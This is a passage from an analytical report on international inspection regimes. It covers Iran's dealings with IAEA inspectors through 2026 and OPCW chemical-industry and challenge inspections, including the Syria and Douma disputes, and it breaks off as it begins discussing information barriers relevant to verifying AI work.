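Iran promised not to build nuclear weapons when it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). The treaty also requires Iran to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a system of accounting and inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) applies these safeguards to all nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities for as long as Iran belongs to the treaty.

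Several clauses protect Iran. Inspectors normally give between a day's and a week's notice, and Iranian officials can accompany them. If the government asks, inspectors must examine especially sensitive design information inside Iran. The agency may not share what it learns with any state, but it can give its board of governors specific information when the agency's work requires it. This exception is large because the board's 35 member states include the United States.

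If the board finds that the agency cannot rule out diversion, it can report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran can take most disputes with the agency to arbitration, but not a dispute over that finding.

Iran can still reject an inspector after accepting them, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the board can consider what to do.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016) reproduces the deal. Iran promised to accept 130 to 150 inspectors and to give them daily access to Natanz, a plant that enriches uranium by concentrating the form needed for a bomb. Iran would "generally allow" inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. It had none with the United States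 or Israel, so this wording could keep out Americans and Israelis without naming them. Inspectors from Britain, France and Germany remained eligible, although their governments had also negotiated against Iran.

The deal set a timetable for inspecting suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. The agency had to give its reasons in writing, and Iran could suggest another way to settle the question. If they could not agree within 14 days, the deal's eight members had a week to decide the matter with at least five votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had five votes. Iran had therefore agreed that its opponents could open a site to inspectors within 24 days even if Russia and China sided with Iran.

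Iran had a lot to gain in return, but lost much of it when the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67% and close to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

### Losing the enrichment experts

In January 2023 a Russian inspector noticed that Iran had altered a group of uranium-enriching centrifuges without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The change had pushed enrichment up to 83.7%. Later that year Iran withdrew its approval of the inspector, according to diplomats quoted in VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023). In September it rejected several more inspectors. One diplomat said there were eight, all French or German.

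The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, conceded that the safeguards agreement allowed Iran to remove inspectors. But Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, condemned the move as "disproportionate and unprecedented" and estimated that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. Iran's foreign ministry called it retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

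Iran may have excluded the French and German inspectors to retaliate against their governments, but that does not explain why it excluded the Russian, whose government usually supports Iran at the IAEA. In his case, Iran may simply have wanted to get rid of an observant inspector.

The eight were a small fraction of the more than 100 inspectors the agency had assigned to Iran, but according to the same diplomat, their removal left only one enrichment expert on the team. A senior diplomat thought that probably fewer than five other people with the right knowledge were available. A state can use the right to reject named inspectors to exclude competent inspectors as well as to protect itself from biased ones.

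### How access broke down

The board's 2025 finding followed a dispute over traces of old uranium that inspectors had detected at places Iran had never declared. In May 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) judged that three such places had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that Iran had not credibly explained the material. On June 12 the board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to "non-compliance", in a resolution published by the IAEA (2025). Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna argued that the board would undermine its own role if it did nothing. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant.

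Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day and continued until June 24. The United States struck three of them on June 22. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. These dates come from an agency report of November 13, 2026, reproduced by the Iranian news site Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

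| Period | Where inspectors could go |
|---|---|
| Second half of June 2025 | Nowhere |
| From their return after that war until late February 2026 | Every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant, but none of the bombed ones |
| February 28 to late May 2026 | Nowhere |
| June to early December 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Grossi said it covered every facility and required Iran to report on the bombed ones and the material in them, according to Iran International. By November the agency had carried out about a dozen inspections, but none at the bombed enrichment plants. On November 20 the board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran responded the same day by cancelling the Cairo agreement,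 according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). Russia had opposed a resolution, objecting in its IAEA delegation's *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) that Grossi had not asked for one in his latest report.

Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in February 2026 to advise on verification. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all inspections for a second time. Grossi told the board that the agency returned to Bushehr at the start of June (IAEA, 2026).

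On June 17 President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum meant to end the war. A final agreement would decide what happened to the enriched uranium, and one option was to dilute it inside Iran under the agency's supervision. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Grossi thought the memorandum already required access, while Iran insisted that key sites stay closed until the final agreement. Trump declared the memorandum over on July 8, before the two sides had settled the question.

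On September 9 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, three voted against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstained, according to Stephanie Liechtenstein's Associated Press report *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). One member could not vote because it owed the agency money. According to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the non-compliance still concerned the old traces, although access to the bombed sites had become a separate dispute. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

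It did not restore access. In its November report the agency asked Iran for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In early December the agency still could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

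### Whether secrets leaked

Iran complained about leaks long before the bombing. In a statement carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2014), the government objected that an IAEA report contained "numerous confidential technical details" from inspections. It cited the secrecy clause of the safeguards agreement, but that clause lets the IAEA tell its board what the board needs to know. Confidentiality is weakest after the board receives the reports. Newspapers often quote them within days, and Tabnak published one itself.

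The accusation has since become more serious. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, but gives no evidence for this. Grossi has offered to take Iran's legitimate security concerns into account during inspections, which addresses Iran's fear of exposure more than its accusation against him.

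However, the agency could help an attacker without leaking anything or breaking its rules, simply by reporting to its board. The board's resolution of November 2025 asked Grossi to report the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's uranium. If Iran had told inspectors where the uranium was, the resolution would have called for the agency to tell a board that included the United States, which had bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities five months earlier. Iran's mission in Vienna argued in November 2026 that attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets.

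### Political reports and foreign intelligence

Iran complains of politics both in what the agency writes and in where it gets its information. In its official reply to the May 2025 report, Iran objected to the agency's discussion of Iranian enrichment to 60%, which the treaty does not forbid and which inspectors were monitoring at the time. A commentator in the blog post *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025) thinks Iran may have a point, because the agency's mandate is to verify agreements, while Grossi had repeatedly voiced concern about the stockpile in public.

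Iranian officials also question Grossi's motives. Abushamala (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Esmaeil Baqaei told Grossi to stop making political statements that looked like "electoral campaigning". Argentina had nominated Grossi for UN secretary-general. A candidate for that job needs to avoid a Russian or Chinese veto as well as an American one, so Grossi's ambition would not give him a reason to please only one side.

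The charge fits the board better than the inspectors. The board's members are governments that vote according to their interests, and one of the two states that had bombed Iran helped to propose the September resolution. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called that resolution a "political tool" and said it had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) praised the agency's work as independent and impartial. Both descriptions are unsurprising given who gave them. Even if the inspectors are impartial, an inspected state may not care much about the difference between them and the political body that receives their reports.

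Najafi also argues that the board closed all questions about Iran's past nuclear work in 2015. Grossi replied in October 2026 that the recent resolutions instead concern possible undeclared material that the agency has identified since 2020 and Iran has not explained.

An official Iranian statement, reproduced in the blog post *Tehran* (2025), accuses Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, of relying on documents forged by Israel. The agency has no spies, so it depends partly on governments to learn where undeclared work might have taken place. The IAEA said in a February 2025 report that evaluating all the relevant information available to it is essential. In 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad, one of the three places in the May report, as a secret nuclear warehouse.

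A government that supplies such information can steer inspectors towards its enemy's secrets but cannot so easily control what they find. A forged document might send inspectors to the wrong place, but the forgery would not explain any uranium they found there. Foreign documents could matter more to the agency's conclusion that the sites had belonged to one organised programme, because traces of uranium alone cannot show that.

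One protection is to let the accused state see the evidence. The 2015 deal required the agency to share relevant information when it asked to visit an undeclared site, which gave Iran a chance to challenge a false tip. But governments may hold back their best intelligence if the accused state could use it to identify the source.

### Condemning the attacks

On November 29, 2026, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the UN nuclear watchdog could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) cites Iranian state media as the source of the remarks.

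After the first attacks, Grossi told the board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute. In June 2026 he called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" and denied having double standards. But in these statements he condemned attacks in general and did not accuse the United States or Israel of breaking the law. When the second war began, Grossi opened his statement to the board, published by the IAEA (2026), by saying only that everyone had been following the attacks "with concern".

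The agency did more in 1981, when its board condemned Israel by name for bombing an Iraqi reactor. According to Savage Minds, Iran's mission cites declassified American documents as evidence that Washington then threatened the agency's budget to prevent Israel's full suspension. If that is right, Iran has some reason to suspect that money affects what the agency says about its largest members, and the threat explains why a director general might hesitate to criticise them.

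### Whether the duties survive a war

Even if Iran is right about the condemnation, the safeguards agreement does not make inspections depend on one. *The Jewish Press*, an American newspaper hostile to Iran's government, makes this point about the treaty in *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), and the text of the agreement supports it. Grossi has repeatedly told Iran that it cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. According to TRT World, he told the Financial Times that Iran could not stay in the treaty "and then not comply with obligations".

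Iran answers that the attacks changed what the agreement can require. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025) argued that the attacks had made normal verification "legally impossible and materially impracticable", since damaged plants might be contaminated and Iranian technicians could not safely enter them while the attackers were threatening to return. Iran Daily, a state newspaper, adds that the standard safeguards agreement assumes normal conditions, not war.

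The practical argument is convincing for the weeks of bombing, when the agency withdrew its own people, but less so for the months between the two wars. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, so the site was evidently safe enough for some people to visit. Iran could also have reported on its uranium in writing without letting inspectors in, although this would have revealed its location to the board.

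The legal argument for suspending inspections is even weaker. Iran could end the agreement by leaving the treaty, but it has chosen to stay, and the agreement gives it no general right to suspend inspections. The lack of such a clause clarifies Iran's obligations to the agency, but it is less useful for predicting what a government will do under threat of bombing.

### Findings and the case for war

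Iranian officials blame the agency for giving Israel a justification for its first attack. In September 2026 Baqaei accused Grossi of turning the agency into a link in a chain from technical reporting to war, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026).

A day is too short to plan a campaign against several nuclear sites, so the board's finding can hardly have been the origin of Israel's plan, although the dates make the accusation easy to believe. The finding may have affected when Israel attacked or how it justified the attack. The board had found that Iran had failed to cooperate over undeclared material, but not that it was building a bomb. Most of the material was linked to work that the agency thought had ended two decades earlier.

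Supporters of the strikes do use the agency's figures. *The Jewish Press* attributes the strikes to Iran's 440 kilograms of enriched uranium and its refusal to account for them. The figure is the agency's estimate from before the June 2025 attacks, but Iran's refusal to let inspectors check the stock came after them. Supporters can therefore cite an accurate figure while getting the order of events wrong, and the inspector has little control over this.

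A similar problem arose at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. In September 2026 Trump warned that the United States had seen activity there and could strike the site. The same week, Grossi said that inspectors had not been able to enter and that satellite images showed new activity. Grossi's statement did not cause Trump's warning, which came first, but it gave the suspicion behind the warning the support of an independent body.

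Grossi has also made statements that weaken the case for attacking Iran. In October 2025 he said movement near the uranium stockpile did not imply that Iran was enriching again. A year later he said that nothing suggested Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. These statements are some evidence against the charge that the agency tailored its findings to suit Iran's enemies.

### The cost of an accurate report

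In Iraq, the United States misused the inspectors' access to collect information outside their mandate. In Iran, even the inspectors' proper work can be a danger to the state, because a member of the board may act on their report. An inspector who is honest, keeps to the mandate and reports only to the board can therefore still lose the state's cooperation.

The earlier inequality, b > q × f × L, leaves this out because it counts only the harm from leaks. A fuller version is

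b > q × f × L + r × H

Here r is how much admitting inspectors changes the chance of an attack, and H is the harm an attack would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspection has a benefit of 10 for a state, that the state expects leaks to do 4 units of harm, and that an attack would do 100. It accepts inspectors only if they raise the chance of an attack by less than 6 percentage points. If the inspectors never leak, the limit rises to 10 points. If accurate reports raise the chance of an attack by 12 points, the state refuses even inspectors who never leak.

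The value of r can also be negative, since inspectors may reassure a potential attacker. *The Jewish Press* calls transparency "the surest protection against attack". This is hard for Iran to believe, because Israel attacked facilities that inspectors were still monitoring. But the board had just found Iran in breach of its obligations, so the attack is weak evidence about how safe a state with a clean record would be.

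Between the wars, Iran admitted the agency's inspectors to undamaged facilities but kept them out of the bombed ones. Fear of another attack can explain the difference, because an inspection of a bombed plant would show the attackers what their bombs had missed. A wish to hide the uranium explains it equally well, since much of it had been at those plants. General distrust of the agency cannot explain it. Eslami says the restriction is a wartime security measure and that Iran would readmit inspectors everywhere after the war, but nobody can test that until then.

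### What the agency could have done differently

Grossi could name the United States and Israel when condemning the attacks. This would meet the demand Eslami made on November 29, but Gharibabadi had demanded a permanent end to the war two weeks earlier, so Iran might still not open any sites. The agency could also lose American support. A stronger reason to name them is consistency with what the board did in 1981.

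Grossi could also have said less in public about matters outside the safeguards agreement, such as how worrying 60% enrichment was. That would have removed one of Iran's better arguments with little harm to verification. It probably would not have stopped the board from acting, because the June 2025 finding was based on Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces.

Withholding or softening the May 2025 report would have been much worse. The board had asked for it six months earlier, and governments that caught the agency protecting Iran would have stopped believing its reassurances about any country. Israel and the United States would still have had their own intelligence.

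The most useful change would be for the agency to give its board less detail. It could report whether the amounts of uranium matched Iran's declarations without revealing which tunnel held the uranium. The safeguards agreement already limits the board to information that the agency's work requires. However, the board has asked for locations, so its members would have to agree to reports that omit them. Withholding locations may also protect Iran less because American satellites already watch the main sites.

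The agency could not have prevented the attacks, because it has no power over the attacking states. It also could not stop its board from passing the resolution that ended the Cairo agreement. A credible promise by the United States and Israel not to bomb inspected sites would do more to reduce Iran's fear than any change at the agency. Even that might not be enough, since Iran removed the enrichment experts almost two years before the first air strikes.

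## Chemical weapons inspectors in commercial plants

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit about 200 industrial sites a year. Many of these sites belong to private companies, which mainly fear losing trade secrets. The chemical industry helped write the rules for the visits, which have continued for almost thirty years. But the OPCW's investigations of chemical attacks in Syria split its member states, and Russia accused it of bias.

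### How industry came to accept inspectors

A ban on chemical weapons has to cover civilian factories, because some industrial chemicals can readily be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Satellite images cannot show what a reactor is making, so the governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva wanted inspectors inside the plants. Few earlier arms control treaties had sent inspectors into private factories.

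Chemical companies took part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). According to *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a fact sheet from the American debate over ratification, they helped draft the inspection procedures and the protections for business secrets, and ran their own tests of the procedures. Their American trade body told senators that "we helped write the provisions".

Governments also held national trial inspections, in which officials acted as inspectors at working plants in their own countries and reported what had gone wrong. In February 1992, Australia submitted a paper on one such trial to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that finished negotiating the treaty that year. Britain also practised challenge inspections at its own military sites, which helped it work out how managed access could protect secrets. Trials like these could show how long an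 inspection took and which records it exposed, but they were a poor test of whether a company would trust foreign inspectors, because most of the inspectors came from the same country as the plant.

Companies also had a commercial reason to want the treaty. Its members may not trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with countries outside it, so a firm whose government stayed out could lose customers. Once a government joined, national law bound every firm, including those that had no part in drafting the treaty. The industry consented collectively, and an individual company could not later withdraw that consent.

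Some Americans still feared industrial espionage. At a 1997 hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the presiding senator warned that foreign competitors could use the inspections to spy on companies. The fact sheet estimated that about 140 American companies would probably face routine inspections, and many belonged to the trade body that backed the treaty. The fact sheet was meant to win votes, but the companies' support is persuasive because their own secrets were at risk. The Senate approved the treaty on condition that no samples leave the United States for analysis. Congress later let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

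### A routine inspection

Suppose a company makes thiodiglycol for ink. It reports its production to its government, which declares the plant to the OPCW. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers those with some legitimate uses, such as thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Governments must also declare many plants that make no listed chemical but could make one.

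The OPCW's staff, known as the Technical Secretariat, then choose which plants to visit. They select Schedule 2 plants according to risk, and Schedule 3 and unlisted plants partly at random, with adjustments to spread the visits among countries. Trapp, who helped negotiate the treaty and worked at the OPCW for 13 years, compares this approach to spot checks in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), and contrasts it with the strict accounting of nuclear safeguards. Because selection does not imply suspicion, a company can host inspectors without appearing to be accused.

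The government gets at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 plant, and at least 120 hours for a Schedule 3 or unlisted plant. It can reject named inspectors, but only before that notice arrives. Iran used a similar right to remove the nuclear agency's enrichment experts. The company cannot reject inspectors itself, so if it distrusts someone, it must persuade its government to object in time.

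According to guidance from India's national authority, NACWC, its officials arrive before the inspectors to help the plant prepare. A member of the plant's staff then briefs the inspectors for up to three hours on subjects including the plant's main activities, safety, restrictions on access and the rules on confidentiality.

The inspectors tour the plant, question staff and compare production records with the government's declaration. They have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and up to 24 at the others. They need to know how much thiodiglycol the company made and where it went, but not how the company made it so cheaply. Under managed access, staff might cover a screen that shows reactor temperatures and show the inspectors the storage tanks and sales records instead.

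Sampling is riskier for the company because a full chemical analysis could reveal a recipe. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, plant or government representatives normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the government can keep duplicates. The inspectors analyse samples on site where possible. They can set their instrument to report only matches with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that the company's other ingredients stay hidden.

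Before leaving, the team gives its hosts written preliminary findings and a list of everything it is taking away. It then has ten days to write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The government can attach comments. The report remains confidential, so the company has less need for the redaction rights that AI companies want when evaluators publish.

### What happens if a secret leaks

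Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave the organisation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the director-general must discipline anyone who breaks the rules and can waive that person's legal immunity in serious cases. But the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose valuable formula was leaked could not claim compensation from it.

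A Confidentiality Commission can consider disputes between a member state and the organisation. According to OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its 20 members serve in a personal capacity, with four from each of five regional groups. The current members include Russian, Chinese, Iranian and British nationals. This gives rival governments some assurance that their opponents do not control the process. A company still has to rely on its government to bring a complaint.

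Each year the Secretariat updates member states on how it handles confidential information, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). There is no public count of breaches. The best-known case involved two inspectors who had worked on the Syrian investigations, and the confidential material concerned the organisation's own work rather than a company's products. The lack of a well-known leak of industrial information is mildly reassuring, though a company might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet.

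By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024 and marked its 500th in China. India received one inspection in 1997, a peak of 27 in 2013 and 14 in 2024.

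Governments have also tried not to embarrass one another over routine failings. By the end of 1999 almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing. Trapp recounts that the organisation treated many such failings as "implementation deficiencies" and offered help, to avoid the political hostility that accusations of non-compliance might cause. It was similarly tactful when the United States and Russia were about to miss the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. The decision on handling the delay used the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble. This tact helped keep governments cooperative, but it also meant that routine work seldom tested whether they would accept an unwelcome finding.

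### Challenge inspections

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state learns of it at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Under the Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, it can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site, though they can monitor the exits while they wait. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41 states) vote to do so, and an accused great power has no veto.

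According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection as of October 2025, and there is no public record of one since. The organisation only holds exercises. In 2002 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together 28 experts from eight countries to work through the logistical and political problems a real inspection might cause.

The mere possibility of a challenge inspection may deter some cheating, which would leave fewer cases to investigate. It did not deter Syria, which hid weapons from the organisation for years after joining. Several other explanations can operate at the same time, as a simple illustration shows. A state gains from requesting an inspection when

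p × V > (1 − p) × C + R + A

Here p is the chance that inspectors find proof, V is the value of that proof, C is the loss from a failed accusation, R is the harm from retaliation, and A is what the accuser could gain through another channel. Suppose V is 20, C is 10 and R is 2. With no other channel, the accuser needs at least a 40% chance of proof for an accusation to be worthwhile. If A is 6, the threshold is 60%, and if R also rises to 8, the threshold is 80%. A host with several days to remove evidence could easily keep the chance of proof below 80%.

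The Syrian case strongly supports fear of failure as an explanation. Trapp thinks members saw excessive political risks in a formal investigation and feared that a botched one would damage the procedure. In 2013 the Executive Council gave them an easier route by letting any member name a suspicious site in Syria for inspection. The director-general could judge a visit unwarranted, but the Council could not block it. No member used that route either, so the difficulty of winning a Council vote does not explain their reluctance.

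Fear of retaliation is harder to assess, since governments have little reason to admit it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that challenge inspections go unused when the violator is backed by a great power, which is one reason they want automatic triggers for AI inspections. Russia's support for Syria fits this pattern, but it cannot explain why no government requested a challenge inspection anywhere between 1997 and 2013, before Syria had joined the convention.

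Members usually settled their doubts in private or through the OPCW's ordinary procedures, and this explains more of the record. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW only to confirm some of its findings, including the identity of the nerve agent. Britain alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme but never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW.

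Ukraine has also used other channels. In July 2025 it asked the OPCW to investigate Russia's use of toxic chemicals on the battlefield, according to CBW Magazine's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025). In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation. In DESNZ's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called on the OPCW to identify those responsible and said that the Secretariat had found Ukraine's methodology sound. These channels let the accuser avoid a confrontation over access, but they do not get inspectors into a suspected Russian laboratory.

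### From routine checks to Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, led Western governments to threaten military strikes. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The OPCW and the UN removed more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, and by January 2016 the Secretariat had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared.

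New reports of attacks appeared in 2014, along with doubts about Syria's declaration. The director-general created two teams with the Syrian government's consent. The Fact-Finding Mission examined whether attackers had used chemical weapons, and the Declaration Assessment Team examined whether Syria had declared its whole programme. Neither team relied on the treaty's procedures for investigating suspected violations.

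| | Routine industry inspection | Fact-Finding Mission | Investigation and Identification Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the plant match its declaration? | Did an attacker use chemical weapons in Syria? | Who was responsible? |
| **Basis** | Rules in the treaty | Agreement between the director-general and Syria | Majority vote of member states in 2018 |
| **Possible result** | Questions about a declaration | Confirmation of an attack | A named culprit |

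The first two teams could work because Syria consented, but that consent also left their findings easier to attack. Trapp points out that the members had never negotiated the teams' terms or agreed on a standard of proof. The teams' work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. A government that disliked a finding could therefore also attack the procedure.

In 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible. After it blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, Russia repeatedly vetoed an extension of the body's mandate. Russia and Iran also challenged the integrity of the work done by the Mechanism and the Fact-Finding Mission.

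### The Douma dispute

On April 7, 2018, an attack on the rebel-held town of Douma killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before the Fact-Finding Mission had reached the site. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

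Syria and Russia challenged almost every part of the report. Trapp lists their objections:

- Some findings rested on probabilities or assumptions.
- No evidence supported the reported number of victims.
- The evidence did not show that the gas cylinders had come from an aircraft.
- The mission had chosen its laboratories and witnesses badly.
- It had departed from the convention's procedures and applied double standards.

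The Secretariat answered these objections in writing in May 2019. Investigators of an attack can seldom offer certainty, so the complaint about probabilities is weak by itself, but it was stronger here because nobody had agreed beforehand how much proof the mission needed.

Two inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, also disputed how the organisation had reached its conclusions. A leaked assessment by Henderson favoured the theory that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, an account hostile to the OPCW, reports that the organisation later admitted concealing advice from German experts. In 2020 the director-general, Fernando Arias, replied that the two inspectors' views lacked evidence and that both had breached confidentiality. According to Transcend Media Service, Whelan successfully challenged his censure before an international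 labour tribunal. That tribunal rules on employment disputes, so his success does not establish what happened in Douma.

The inspectors' dissent is harder to dismiss than Russia's objections, because they had worked on the investigation and had no ally to protect. But the organisation's Investigation and Identification Team re-examined the question and, in January 2023, rejected the theory that someone had staged the scene. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Critics can reply that this team belonged to the organisation whose conduct was in dispute.

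### The power to name those responsible

The OPCW could name a culprit in 2023 because its members had voted in June 2018, by 82 to 24, to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Britain had campaigned for the OPCW to take over this task after Russia ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Opponents argued that the decision amounted to amending the treaty by majority vote and intruded on the Security Council's powers.

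Trapp answers that the decision is legally binding and that the OPCW does not act as a tribunal. Its investigators gather evidence about who carried out an attack, and the member states decide what to do about it. However, states that had accepted a technical inspectorate could still object that its role had changed.

Syria refused to deal with the new team. In April 2021, after the team had blamed Syria's air force for several attacks, the other members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. Around the same time, Syria began refusing a visa to the Declaration Assessment Team's leading expert, which stalled talks about its undeclared weapons. The timing suggests that being blamed made Syria less cooperative with inspectors who had a different job. But Syria also had weapons to hide, and it had been misleading the inspectors long before they could assign blame.

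Evidence of that deception grew after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave the organisation documents and access to sites that inspectors had been unable to enter. In January 2026, Syria's representative told the Security Council that the country had moved from manipulation to partnership, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons that May and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The new government has a strong motive to discredit Assad, but it would have had difficulty fabricating the bombs. The discovery supports the inspectors' long-standing doubts about Syria's declaration, though it does not show who attacked Douma. Members have since restored Syria's rights, according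 to FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

### Whether blame cost the organisation trust

For its first 15 years, the OPCW's Executive Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus. In late 2018, the members had to vote on the OPCW's budget, which included money for the new investigators, and passed it by 99 votes to 27. China and Russia proposed a decision on "preserving the integrity" of the OPCW, which lost by 82 to 30. Iran's deputy foreign minister was still calling for a return to consensus in November 2026, according to Mehr News' *Chemical arms are unjustifiable under any circumstances*.

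Trapp traces this division to the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which preceded the 2018 decision. Russia was protecting its ally Syria, and by the time of the vote Britain had accused Russia of the Salisbury poisoning. Russia would probably have opposed even a neutral investigator who blamed Syria. Still, the power to assign blame gave Russia more to oppose within the OPCW.

Routine inspections have suffered much less. China still hosts inspectors, and Russia, China and Iran all have nationals on the Confidentiality Commission. These governments may cooperate more for the trade and influence that membership brings than out of trust in the Secretariat, but they have not extended their quarrel over Syria to refusing industrial visits in general. A routine visit threatens them less because it mostly puts commercial secrets at risk and seldom leads to a serious accusation.

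A shortage of money is now a more immediate threat to the visits. The Secretariat told all its divisions to pause operations from December 1, 2026, because members had not paid about €20 million, roughly a quarter of the year's budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Governments also pay late for domestic reasons, so late payment alone is not a sign of distrust.

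A separate body for assigning blame might have kept the routine inspectors out of the dispute. States that objected to the investigators in 2018 could have refused to fund them without voting against the budget for inspecting chemical plants. Russia would not necessarily have trusted such a body, since it vetoed the one that existed.

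## Checking compliance without revealing secrets

Chemical weapons inspectors can set an instrument to report only the chemicals that matter to the treaty. An information barrier applies the same idea to nuclear warheads. It is a device, with rules for using it, that measures something secret and gives inspectors only an answer both sides agreed to reveal. Britain and Norway began designing one in 2007. Several proposals for checking AI work in rival states depend on similar equipment.

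### How an information barrier works

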